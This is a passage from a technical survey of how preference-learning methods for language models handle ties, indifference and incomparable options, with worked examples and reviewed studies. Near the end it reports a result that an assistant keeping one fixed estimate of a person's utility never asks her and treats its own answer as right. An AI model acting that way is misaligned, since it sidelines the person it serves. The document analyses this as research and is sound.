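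Their proof concerns indifference, but the same arithmetic applies to people who cannot compare the options, since they also add nothing to either side of the margin. A policy can therefore meet the guarantee of winning half its comparisons against every rival even if nobody prefers any of its responses, because each person without a preference counts as half a win. The result for forced choices also requires undecided people to choose at random. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend shuffling the order of the responses to remove position bias, but shuffling does not help with people who always pick the longer response. If everyone did that, the lottery would put all its probability on A. Their experiments cannot show how much this matters, because every simulated person in them has a strict ranking.

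Other guarantees assume that ties do not occur. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) call a response a Condorcet winning response if it beats every other response more than half the time. Assuming that no two distinct responses have a preference probability of exactly one half, they prove that an equilibrium consisting of a single response exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winning response, and that this equilibrium is then unique.

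Both parts of this result fail in the unranked table. A+ alone and B alone are both equilibria, but neither is a Condorcet winning response, because they tie with each other. Liu and colleagues also prove, again assuming no ties, that an equilibrium uses only responses from the winning set, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. In the unranked table the winning set contains all three responses, because B ties with both of the others. It therefore doesn't rule out A, although no equilibrium uses A.

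Liu and colleagues assume no ties because an odd number of annotators cannot split evenly and because a more precise comparison can always resolve a tie. The first reason works only when everyone must pick a winner. If eleven people without a preference toss coins, one response will get a majority by chance. The second reason is plausible when a tie comes from noise or some kinds of ignorance. It fails for indifference, where a more precise comparison would confirm the tie, and for incomparability and parity, where even an improved version of one response leaves the person undecided. The assumption is less surprising in their setting because, for most of their results, they assume that each person strictly ranks all the responses, so any tie must come from disagreement between people.

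Their work gives another reason not to read a mixed policy as a sign of incomparability. If people's strict rankings vary at random as the work assumes, a Condorcet winning response becomes rare as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, the probability that one exists falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses. Nash learning would then usually produce a mixed policy even though everyone could rank all the responses.

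The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states that the maximal lottery is unique for a generic set of majority margins, although "degenerate ties" can produce several. "Generic" is a reasonable description when the margins come from many people with firm and differing views, because an exact tie would be a coincidence. But if most people cannot compare two kinds of response, we should expect ties between them. The penalty still makes the equilibrium unique, but it does so by bringing in the reference policy. This also applies to recent work on images by Hu and colleagues, who use the same penalised objective.

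Changing the payoff of the game would not remove the problem. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace P with a function of P and ask which functions still lead the game to select the Condorcet winning response whenever there is one. The condition is weak. Values of P above one half must give at least the payoff that one half gives, and values below one half must give less. They conclude that the method is robust to errors in the sizes of the learned probabilities, as long as each pair is on the correct side of one half.

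Shi and colleagues also assume that there are no ties, and a tied pair has no correct side. If the learned value for A+ over B in the unranked table is 0.501, A+ becomes a Condorcet winning response, and a model trained without a penalty gives A+ every time. If B instead leads both A+ and A by 0.001, the model gives B every time. The developer can't learn which of these leads reflects a preference by changing the payoff, because the payoff depends only on P.

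## Adding tie labels and the option to abstain

The simplest way to record a missing preference is to give annotators a third button. If the person with the letter can press "tie", a model of her answers gives each pair three probabilities, for A, B and a tie. These three must sum to one, but P(A over B) and P(B over A) no longer have to, so both can be close to zero.

### Two formulas for ties

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties more than fifty years ago. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe the two best-known versions in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. Here, d is the score difference r(A) − r(B) and σ is the Bradley–Terry curve.

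Rao and Kupper assumed in 1967 that a judge fails to notice differences below some threshold α. A then has to lead by more than α to win more than half the time:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-d-\alpha),$$

and a tie gets whatever probability is left. Davidson, in 1970, wanted A's wins and B's wins to stay in the ratio that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. These requirements give

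$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu},$$

where a larger ν makes ties more common. Chen and colleagues choose the constants so that equal responses tie half the time, which means α = log 3 (about 1.10) and ν = 1. The table lists the probabilities of a win for A, a tie and a win for B, in that order:

| Score lead of A | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
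|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.48, 0.42, 0.11 | 0.39, 0.47, 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.71, 0.25, 0.04 | 0.53, 0.39, 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.78, 0.21, 0.01 |

Under both formulas, a tie is most likely when the scores are equal. In Davidson's formula, this is because e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) is smallest at d = 0. A developer who fits either formula therefore treats every tie as evidence that the two scores are close, whatever the annotator meant by it.

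Suppose the person with the letter presses "tie" whenever she has no preference. She picks A+ over A 80% of the time and calls them a tie the other 20%, when she misses the corrected name. She always calls B a tie with either version of A. If she tossed a coin instead of pressing "tie", her answers would produce the unranked table.

The Rao–Kupper model can fit her answers almost perfectly. With scores of −5.7 for A, 0 for B and 5.7 for A+, and a threshold of 10, it predicts that A+ beats A 80% of the time and that B ties with each of them 99% of the time. But this fit puts B exactly halfway between A and A+, which gives A+ a lead over B that she never expressed. It models her as someone with a complete ranking who overlooks small differences (Luce's semiorder again). If the developer keeps the threshold at log 3, the best fit still gives A+ a lead of about 0.68 over B. With a penalty weight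 of 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, score-based training would turn that lead into odds of almost 900 to 1 for A+ over B. So the tie label can improve predictions of what she will press, but the scores still rank B against A and A+.

### Ties in language-model training

Developers often discard pairs of similar responses before training. Chen and colleagues cite the Llama 3 team, which did this before running DPO. To test whether this wastes data, Chen and colleagues built two versions of DPO that handle ties, DPO-RK with the Rao–Kupper formula and DPO-D with Davidson's. Training increases the winner's margin relative to the reference policy when a pair has a winner, and moves the margin towards zero when the pair is tied.

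Chen and colleagues used automatic scores to identify ties. In the translation experiments, a language model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and the BLEURT metric scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summarisation, they first trained an ordinary DPO model and then, for each prompt, counted the pair with the smallest margin as a tie. These ties made up about 15% of the pairs.

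Training plain DPO on the tied pairs, with the slightly better response labelled as the winner, lowered output quality at nearly every distance from the reference policy. Training DPO-RK and DPO-D on the same pairs, labelled as ties, did not. Adding ties also kept policies closer to the reference policy, even under plain DPO. The experiments show that a suitable formula prevents ties from lowering output quality, but not that ties improve it.

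*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) shows that when people who see a tie have to pick a winner, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their answers underestimates every non-zero score difference. The result assumes that the Rao–Kupper formula is correct and that people pick at random when they would have preferred to say "tie". With α = log 3, a true difference of 1 is estimated as 0.77, and a true difference of 2 as 1.61. The error grows with the true difference but stays below 0.51. Half labels cause the same error because they also credit each response with half of every tie.

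Liu and colleagues then used open-source language models to add ties to an existing preference dataset, and found that fine-tuning with the tie model worked better than with the Bradley–Terry model. They say their main limitation is the lack of data with ties labelled by people.

*TODO*, short for Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization, also uses the Rao–Kupper formula. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) note that preference datasets often rank one answer above another when the two are tied. In one pair, GPT-4 gives two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois the same quality score, 8.5, but the dataset lists one as preferred and the other as rejected. They drew sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored responses, with ties making up 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of each set. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on these sets and compared the results with plain DPO.

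Guo and colleagues report that TODO consistently predicted preferences better than DPO, on 1,500 held-out pairs and on a separate benchmark. All of the held-out pairs had a clear winner, so that test did not measure how well the models recognised ties. TODO also did better when the training data had no ties, so part of its advantage must come from something other than learning from tied pairs, namely the threshold α, which requires a larger margin for the winner during training.

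In all of these experiments, either an automatic metric or a language model determined which pairs were ties. The UltraFeedback scores are weighted combinations of several qualities, including helpfulness and honesty, so a more helpful response and a more honest one can get the same total. Guo and colleagues' rule would label them a tie. A person might find that pair very hard to judge, and would not necessarily say the responses were equally good.

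### What people mean by a tie

Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote, provides evidence about ties. Most rating systems treat a draw as a sign that the two models are equally good, and move their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested that assumption on three datasets of text, search and image conversations, totaling about 160,000 comparisons. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws.

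They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. Skipping the updates after draws made the predictions more accurate for all four rating systems they tried, even though they still had to predict draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random didn't help. The average relative gains were small, from 0.5% to 3.0%. For the Bradley–Terry ratings on the search dataset, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.

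Draws depended more on the question than on the models. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, except that draws were slightly less common when the gap was in the largest tenth.

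These results are good evidence against reading a draw as equality between two models, but much weaker evidence against reading it as equality between two responses. A strong and a weak model can both name the capital of France, and their answers are then equally good. In language-model training each response has its own score, so the Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas can handle that case. The results are stronger evidence against using one threshold for every prompt, since ties seem to be more common on some kinds of question.

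They also suggest that few of these draws came from people who were torn between two values. If many had, we would expect more draws on subjective questions, but Tang and colleagues found fewer on the most subjective ones. However, visitors who were torn may have picked a winner anyway or left without voting.

Chatbot Arena has also offered a separate button for "both are bad" since April 2023. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used it to study whether people's standards change. They analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of about 17%, while the share of ties stayed the same. Individual voters also chose "both are bad" more often over time, by about 1.9 points a month.

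The additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner. This suggests that people who press the button may still think one answer is better, but find neither acceptable. A "both are bad" vote therefore depends on an outside standard, whereas a tie compares only the two answers. If a developer merges the two buttons into one "no preference" label, that label's meaning will change as people get used to better models. The "both are bad" button does not help the person with the letter, who thinks A and B are both good. She would have to press "tie", just like someone who thinks they are equal.

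### Coin flips between kidney patients

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, given each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. In their first study, two groups answered the same 15 questions, but 62 people could also answer that a coin flip should decide, while the other 60 had to choose a patient.

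The group with the extra option chose a coin flip 275 times out of 930. If the coin flips were just noise or indifference, there would be two obvious ways to remove them: drop them, or count each as half a vote for each patient, much as Christiano and colleagues did with their incomparable and equal labels. Neither of these reproduces the votes of the group that had to choose:

| | Share of votes for the less popular patient |
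|---|---|
| Coin flips dropped | 11.3% |
| Coin flips counted as half a vote each | 22.7% |
| Group that had to choose | 16.6% |

McElfresh and colleagues reject both rules statistically. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the requests for a coin flip would have to become votes for the more popular patient to match the forced votes. Many people who asked for a coin flip therefore probably leaned towards one patient, and would have chosen that patient if they had to.

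When two patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the one who drank less. When a coin flip was allowed, most people chose it. They could see the difference and knew which patient it favored, but apparently did not think it should decide who got a kidney. A forced-choice dataset would record a strong preference here. The Rao–Kupper explanation for ties, that the judge didn't notice the difference, doesn't fit this case.

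In the second study, McElfresh and colleagues tried to find out why individual people choose a coin flip. They gave 132 people 40 comparisons each, set aside the 26 who never used the option, and fitted several models to everyone else. In one model, people flip a coin when the two patients' values are close. In others, they flip when the values are far apart, when both are low, when both are high, or when neither patient is better on every feature.

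No single explanation fitted most people best. Close values gave the best fit for 27% of people, and high values for both patients gave the best fit for 21%. A small neural network, which offers no explanation, fitted another 28% best. The conflict model, in which a person decides only if one patient is better on every feature, was never the best fit, which may be because the condition is so strict. Someone could be torn between age and dependents without hesitating over every pair that involves a trade-off. The models had only 20 answers per person to learn from, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Still, a tie formula that assumes close values would best describe only a minority of people.

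McElfresh and colleagues connect their close-values model to Chang's parity, but parity is a different idea. Two options on a par can differ a great deal, as long as the difference does not favour either one. A dataset that labels every such pair as having a small difference in value loses the distinction Chang wanted to draw.

### Separate answers for indifference and conflict

A fourth answer would let the person with the letter say whether she doesn't care or is torn. Flanigan and Si tested the idea with their simulated people, whose priorities can support each option separately. The algorithm again had to learn the weights of five features, this time from four kinds of data. In the first, the person must choose and does so exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. In the second, the algorithm discards every undecided answer. In the third, the person can report indecision with a single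 label, and in the fourth, she has separate labels for indifference and conflict.

The table shows results for two settings of the thresholds that determine how often people are undecided. It uses the same measures of error (at most 2) and average loss as the simulation of forced answers.

| Data | Error after 100 questions (thresholds 0.4) | Loss after 25 questions (thresholds 0.4) | Loss after 25 questions (thresholds 0.6) |
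|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answers | 0.16 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Undecided answers ignored | 0.34 | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Separate labels for indifference and conflict | 0.014 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

At thresholds of 0.4, the algorithm with separate labels needed only about 25 questions to get the error below 0.05. Forced answers did better only in the most extreme setting, where the simulated people were undecided about nearly everything. The algorithm learned almost as quickly when it had to estimate the thresholds along with the weights.

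"I can't decide" can be more informative than a choice. Suppose the person with the letter cares only about thoroughness and kindness, and let w be the weight she gives to thoroughness. A leads by 0.8 on thoroughness, and B leads by the same amount on kindness. With a threshold of 0.4 and no noise, she is in conflict if w is between 0.3 and 0.7. If she had to choose and picked A, we would learn only that w is above 0.5.

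Suppose she compares A with another response whose lead on kindness is only 0.4, and she prefers A. Under the same rule, w must be at least 0.54. Together, the two answers place w between 0.54 and 0.70. If she had been forced to choose both times, she would have picked A twice, and w could still be anything from 0.5 to 1. A report of conflict implies that the two sides are roughly balanced, so it limits w from both above and below.

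In the simulation, separate labels were barely better than a single label for all indecision, and the example suggests why. The evidence for A and B adds up to 0.8 whatever the value of w, which is too much for indifference, so if she just says "undecided", the algorithm can infer that she means conflict. But it can do this only because it is given the features that matter and how far the two responses differ on each. A developer training a language model has no such list, so a single label would probably lose more there than in the simulation.

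The simulated people also report their states accurately, apart from some noise, and the algorithm looks for questions whose answers will be useful. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that the benefit may be smaller with real people or randomly chosen questions.

### Abstention by the model

A model, like a person, can abstain from ranking a pair. Eyke Hüllermeier and colleagues have studied rankers that do this when the predicted preference is too uncertain. In a simple version, the ranker places A above B if P(A over B) is above a cut-off such as 0.7, places B above A if it is below 0.3, and otherwise abstains. Raising the cut-off leaves more pairs unranked but should make the remaining rankings more reliable.

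Using the Rao–Kupper model to sort pairs into wins and ties leads to the same rule. With Chen and colleagues' settings for DPO-RK, a tie is the most likely outcome whenever the scores differ by less than about 0.85. That corresponds to a Bradley–Terry probability between 0.3 and 0.7.

The cut-off also has to prevent cycles, because a partial ranking cannot place A above B, B above C and C above A. In Munos and colleagues' example with three groups, each of the three responses beats one of the others with probability 2/3. A cut-off of 0.6 would keep all three preferences and produce a cycle, while a cut-off of 0.7 would remove all three and leave no ranking.

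When the ranker abstains, we still don't know why the probability was near one half. Several earlier examples show this with a cut-off of 0.7:

- For the unranked table, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives 0.76 for A+ over A and 0.64 for the two comparisons with B. The ranker puts A+ above A and leaves B unranked, which is exactly right.
- For the equal table, it puts A+ above both A and B, which is also right, but it abstains on A and B although they are equally good.
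- For the blunt and kind comments on 1,000 different letters, it abstains every time, even though every annotator had a firm preference.
- For a rhyming response unlike anything in the data, a neural network might return 0.9, and the ranker would not abstain despite having no relevant evidence.

This kind of abstention is calculated from P, so it cannot restore a distinction that P has lost. In the first example, the cut-off does help somewhat by removing the small leads that were artifacts of the Bradley–Terry fit, but it would also remove small leads that were real.

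Language models used as annotators can abstain more directly, by choosing an option for it. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked several language models from 2024 and 2025 14 of the kidney questions, with a coin flip as an option. The models chose it much less often than people did. Changing the option to "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" affected some models, but indecision remained rare.

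They then fine-tuned four small open models on 3,960 human answers, some of which were coin flips. The models did start to choose coin flips, but more than 60% of their undecided answers were on questions where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the coin flips that people did choose. One likely reason is that the data came from 132 people who differ in when they want a coin flip, and a model can't account for those differences without information about whose answer it is predicting. Newer models may do better. But a developer who replaces human annotators with a language model and finds few ties learns little about how often people would be undecided.

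### Effort, private meanings and confusion

The most obvious objection to extra buttons is that people will use them to avoid work. Reading two long responses takes several minutes, while pressing "tie" takes a second. Suppose A has a real lead of 2, so careful readers pick it 88% of the time, but people press "tie" without reading 30% of the time. If the developer labels each tie as one half, the average label for A falls to 0.77 and the learned lead to about 1.2. Dropping the ties would keep the average label at 0.88, as long as people skip all pairs equally often.

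But dropping sincere ties is wrong because, as an earlier section showed, it can make a person in conflict look more decided than someone with a real preference. The developer would need to handle lazy and sincere ties differently, but both have the same label. A small cost for not choosing, like the 30 pence in Gerasimou's experiment, discourages lazy answers, though it also pushes some undecided people into picking a winner.

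People also use the same label in different ways. In the kidney study, the models that best explained the coin flips varied from person to person, and in Chatbot Arena the same voters became quicker to say that both answers were bad. Flanigan and Si's algorithm can learn each person's thresholds, so it can handle people who need more or less evidence before they decide. It would not help if one person says "undecided" when both options are bad and another says it when both are good. Clear instructions might help, but their wording will influence the answers.

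It is also unclear whether people can reliably tell indifference from conflict in themselves. Some evidence suggests they can recognise conflict. Flanigan and Si cite experiments on moral dilemmas in which many participants reported it while judging them. For the pairs that matter most, a developer could check an "equally good" label by also asking for a choice between A+ and B. If the person with the letter doesn't prefer A+, the label was probably wrong, or she missed the correction.

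### What the labels still merge

The table shows the answer the person with the letter would most naturally give under each scheme if she is careful, honest and not forced to choose. In each column she has a different reason for having no preference between A and B.

| Answers available besides A and B | She is indifferent | She is torn, and A and B are on a par | She is torn, and A and B are incomparable | She lacks information about the letter |
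|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | tie | tie | tie | tie |
| Tie; both are bad | tie | tie | tie | tie |
| Coin flip | coin flip | coin flip | coin flip | coin flip |
| Equally good; cannot compare | equally good | cannot compare | cannot compare | cannot compare |
| Indifferent; conflicted | indifferent | conflicted | conflicted | unclear |

An "I need more information" button would help with the last column, but only if she knows that something is missing. Tie labels also make disagreement between people easier to see, because ten ties no longer look like five votes for each response. This benefit is lost if the developer converts the ties into labels of one half.

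None of the schemes separates parity from incomparability. "Conflicted" describes only the person's state of mind. "Cannot compare" sounds closer to incomparability, but someone who thinks A and B are on a par has no better label to choose.

A developer could add a label for parity, worded "comparable, but neither better nor equal". Few annotators would know when to use it, and philosophers who understand it disagree about whether it ever applies. Chang might choose it for A and B while Raz chose "cannot compare", and their choices between responses would not help the developer decide which label was correct.

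## Adding confidence, intervals or sets of probabilities

Tie labels rely on the annotator to classify her own state of mind. A developer can also keep the two buttons and record something else with each answer, such as how sure the annotator was or how long she took, or replace the single value of P with an interval or a set.

De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of Models versus Models of Symmetry*, use a coin toss to explain what a set of probabilities can add. Someone has to choose between betting one euro on heads and betting one euro on tails, both at even odds. If she knows the coin is fair, she is indifferent. If she knows nothing about the coin, which might be loaded or have two heads, she also has no reason to prefer either bet, but De Cooman and Miranda call this indecision and think it is a mistake to treat it as indifference. A single probability can't distinguish these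 cases, because one half is the only value that treats heads and tails alike.

A credal set, meaning a set of probabilities, can represent the difference between a coin known to be fair and a coin whose bias is unknown. The set for the fair coin contains only one half, written as the interval [0.5, 0.5], while the set for the unknown coin might be [0.1, 0.9]. One bet is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every probability in the set.

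If the heads bet pays ten cents more whatever the outcome, it leads by 4p − 1.9 euros, where p is the probability of heads. For the fair coin the lead is ten cents, so she now prefers the heads bet. For the unknown coin the lead could be anything from −1.50 to 1.70 euros, so she is still undecided. Her answers follow the same pattern as those of the person with the letter, even though both bets pay in euros and their payoffs are comparable, so ignorance alone can produce this pattern.

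The difference is that more evidence would help her. After 10,000 tosses with 5,000 heads, a reasonable interval would be about [0.49, 0.51]. The lead would then be between 6 and 14 cents, so the ten cents would decide her choice. An obvious test for a wide interval is therefore whether it narrows as data come in. The test is harder to apply to preferences than to coins, because the result depends on what the interval measures.

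### Stated confidence

The easiest second quantity to collect is the annotator's own report of how sure she is. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) collected reports of this kind in online experiments with more than 3,000 people. In one task, people stated the guaranteed amount of money they valued as much as a lottery, then estimated the percent chance that their true valuation was within a one-dollar window around that amount. They reported at least some uncertainty in more than 80% of these decisions.

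People who reported being less certain varied their answers more when they faced the same problem again, so asking about confidence once gives a developer some of the information that would otherwise require repeated questions. Making the problems more complex also made people less certain.

But Enke and Graeber describe the measure as a composite. It can reflect uncertainty about one's own preferences, difficulty combining the parts of a problem, poor memory or a failure to understand probability. If the person with the letter says she is 55% sure, she may be torn between thoroughness and kindness, or she may not know whether A's advice is right.

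The question also assumes that there is a best answer to be unsure about. In *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, Enke and Graeber define cognitive uncertainty as people's uncertainty about their best decision, given their preferences. Someone who has concluded that A and B are incomparable may be quite certain of that, but neither 0% nor 100% would express it. An indifferent person's answer depends on the wording of the question. She should say 0% if asked how sure she is that her choice is better than the alternative, and 100% if asked how sure she is that it is at least as good.

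People also use one half to report ignorance. In Enke and Graeber's experiments, less certain people gave probabilities closer to 50:50. In an article for VoxEU, Enke and Graeber recall that intelligence officers gave Barack Obama probabilities from 30% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan, and that Obama replied that it was 50:50. His reply reduced a wide interval to one half, as a developer does by storing "A, but I'm only 50% sure" as a label of 0.5.

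### Response times

Response times require no extra effort from annotators. Most work on them uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence builds up over time, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a barrier at +a (she picks A) or −a (she picks B). The average speed of the build-up, called the drift, is the difference r between the two options' values. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the resulting formulas:

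$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ar}}, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a\tanh(ar)}{r},$$

with a mean time of a² when r is zero. The choice formula is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. The table applies both formulas with a = 1, in arbitrary units of time.

| Who answers | Share who pick A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a drift of zero | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Half would pick A 90% of the time, half would pick B 90% of the time | 0.50 | 0.73 |
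| Half would pick A 99% of the time, half would pick B 99% of the time | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Everyone would pick A 60% of the time | 0.60 | 0.99 |

Response times can therefore separate firm disagreement between people from a shared lack of preference, which the choices alone cannot do. They are much less useful for detecting a slight preference, because a person who picks A 60% of the time takes almost exactly as long to choose as one who picks it half the time.

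Response times don't separate indifference from conflict either, at least in this model. The drift depends only on the difference between the options, so Flanigan and Si's evidence scores of 0.02 each and 0.40 each both give zero drift and the same mean time. In practice, someone who doesn't care may press a button at once. A lower barrier can represent this, but then a choice probability of one half with fast responses becomes ambiguous. A mean time of 0.43 could come from people who firmly disagree, with a barrier of 1, or from people with no preference, with a barrier of 0.65.

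Reading time is a further problem for language models because, as Sawarni and colleagues point out, it can depend on the text. A line-by-line critique takes longer to read than four kind sentences, even when choosing between them is easy.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) gives a more general result that does not require the drift-diffusion model. It assumes only that people decide faster when they perceive a larger difference in value at that moment. Suppose the person with the letter picks A on half of twenty occasions, and her choices of A are consistently faster than her choices of B. The differences she perceives must then tend to be larger when they favour A than when they favour B, so on average she values A more. This holds for any distribution of the noise, so response times can reveal a preference even at a probability of exactly one half.

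If her choices of A and B are equally fast, the same theorem implies that A and B have equal value. This is the only conclusion it allows, because the models it covers assign every option a value. Suppose the same holds for A+ and B, but she clearly prefers A+ to A. The three results contradict each other, so no model of this kind fits her answers, even if each comparison has its own kind of noise. This strengthens the small-improvement test by ruling out the explanation that comparisons with B are simply noisier. But the strengthened test requires frequencies and times that match exactly, and with real data a small difference in value could always go undetected.

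Recent machine learning research mostly uses response times to improve estimates of values, not to explain why a preference probability is one half. Sawarni and colleagues assume that all annotators have the same values. They estimate r by dividing the average choice, coded as +1 or −1, by the mean response time. This estimate is zero for each of the first three rows of the table.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimate the average drift across people who may disagree. Suppose 40% of people prefer A with a drift of 2, and 60% prefer B with a drift of 0.76. By the formula above, A wins half the time, but the average drift is 0.34 in A's favour because A's supporters feel more strongly. Echenique and colleagues prove that their method recovers this average from enough data, even if each anonymous person answers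 only once. They assume that everyone has the same barrier. They tested the method on synthetic data and on choices between payments at different times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly shows that binary choices alone cannot always adapt a reward model to new people, while choices with response times can.

None of this has much practical effect yet. Echenique and colleagues say that the standard datasets for language models don't record response times.

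### Ensembles and intervals that narrow

For a model, the second quantity is usually disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models such as the reward predictors that Christiano and colleagues trained on different samples of their comparisons. The ensemble's lowest and highest predictions form an interval, and we can check whether it narrows.

Suppose half of the answers favour A. A standard 95% interval for P is about [0.19, 0.81] after ten answers and [0.47, 0.53] after a thousand. These intervals are the same whether everyone finds A and B equally good, everyone finds them incomparable and tosses a coin, or half the population firmly prefers each. When people are forced to choose, the interval measures only the developer's uncertainty about how often they choose each option. That uncertainty shrinks with more answers in all three cases, so incomparability does not produce a wide interval.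 An interval of [0.5, 0.5] therefore tells the developer that the odds are even, but not whether the options are equally good.

Ensemble disagreement can also fail to reveal a lack of relevant data. In the earlier example of training data without rhymes, every model would return exactly one half for two responses that differ only in rhyme, so the ensemble would show no disagreement. Neural networks may disagree more in such cases, but how much depends on how they were initialised and trained.

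The 1,000 letters from confident and discouraged applicants are another example. If no model in the ensemble can distinguish the two kinds of applicant, all their outputs will converge on one half, and more letters of the same sort will only bring the outputs closer together. Disagreement among the models can reveal a shortage of examples, but not that the input leaves out something important.

Credal sets have a similar dependence on how the developer builds them. One simple method starts each member of the set off as if it had already seen s answers, and includes every way of splitting those s answers between A and B. After n real answers, k of them for A, the interval is

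$$\left[\frac{k}{n+s},\; \frac{k+s}{n+s}\right].$$

With five of ten answers for A, this gives [0.42, 0.58] if s is 2 and [0.17, 0.83] if s is 20. Both intervals narrow as n grows. If the developer puts no limit on s in order to be perfectly open-minded, the interval stays at [0, 1] however many answers come in. So an interval that fails to narrow may reflect the starting set rather than anything about the annotators.

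### Sets of utilities

Incomparability needs a different set, one whose members describe the person's values rather than the developer's guesses about her behaviour. Suppose she judges comments by two utility functions. Both count a misspelt name as a fault, but one gives more weight to thoroughness and the other to tact:

| | Thoroughness first | Tact first |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| A | 2.2 | 0 |
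| B | 0 | 4.4 |

She prefers one response to another if and only if it has the higher value on both utilities. A+ has a higher value than A on both. A and A+ each have a higher value than B on the first utility and a lower value on the second. She therefore prefers A+ to A but has no preference between A and B or between A+ and B, which is the pattern we have been trying to represent.

Putting each utility through the Bradley–Terry formula gives an interval for every pair:

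| Comparison | Thoroughness first | Tact first | Interval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 0.90 | 0.90 | [0.90, 0.90] | 0.90 |
| A over B | 0.90 | 0.01 | [0.01, 0.90] | 0.46 |
| A+ over B | 0.99 | 0.10 | [0.10, 0.99] | 0.54 |

The averages look like near-ties, and a developer who stored only those would lose the distinction again.

These intervals should not narrow as data accumulate. More data should let the developer estimate the two ends more precisely, but the ends should stay apart. The narrowing test therefore has to separate the developer's uncertainty about each utility from the distance between the utilities, but a single interval combines the two.

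Cailloux and Destercke describe robust methods, which apply the same unanimity rule to the modeller's ignorance. The modeller collects every ranking that fits the person's answers so far, and concludes that she prefers one option to another only if all of those rankings place it higher. If the modeller knows only that she prefers A+ to A, three strict rankings remain: A+, A, B; A+, B, A; and B, A+, A. They agree only that A+ is better than A, just as her own two utilities do. But if the rankings differ because the modeller lacks information, one more answer, such as "B over A+", could leave a single ranking.

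To keep the two apart, the developer can treat sets of rankings as the candidates. Three rankings form seven non-empty sets, and a person with complete preferences has a set with just one ranking in it. Suppose the person being asked can accept both responses in a pair, and does so for A and B and for A+ and B. If she hasn't overlooked a small difference, her answers exclude every set with one ranking and leave two candidates, the set containing the rankings with B first and B last, and the set of all three. Both give the same unanimous preferences, so the developer can stop, knowing that her preferences are incomplete.

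Benavoli and colleagues show that a model can learn such utilities from choices of this kind. In their example, a simulated person has two hidden utilities and accepts every option that is best on at least one of them. From 100 choices among 60 options, a statistical model recovers both utilities, up to changes of scale that leave the choices the same. Learning from real annotators would be harder, because the simulated person follows the assumed rule exactly and the model is given the right number of utilities at the start.

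### Forcing a person with two utilities to choose

Benavoli and colleagues suppose that when she has to pick one response, she combines her utilities with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. With the scores above, she picks A over B only when the weight on the thoroughness-first utility is above 2/3, and A+ over B when it is above 1/3. She picks A+ over A whatever the weight.

They prove that if the weight stays close to an intended value, her answers look like those of someone with one utility and random noise. The noise is larger when the two utilities favour different responses, and disappears when both favour the same response by the same amount. This is why she looks irrational to a learner that assumes a single utility.

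They worry about an assistant that can act on its own, do nothing, or ask the person it is helping first. They show that if the assistant has a single fixed estimate of her utility and thinks she makes mistakes, it never asks, because it considers its own answer right and hers possibly wrong. In 1,000 simulations, an assistant that kept only its best estimate never asked, while assistants that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. If she can report that options are incomparable and makes no mistakes, asking her is never a dominated choice.

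Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment practice is flawed from the start because it forces people to choose, but their results support a more limited conclusion. The assistant stops asking when it combines forced answers with a fixed estimate. An assistant that represents its uncertainty may still ask in some cases, even if every answer was forced.

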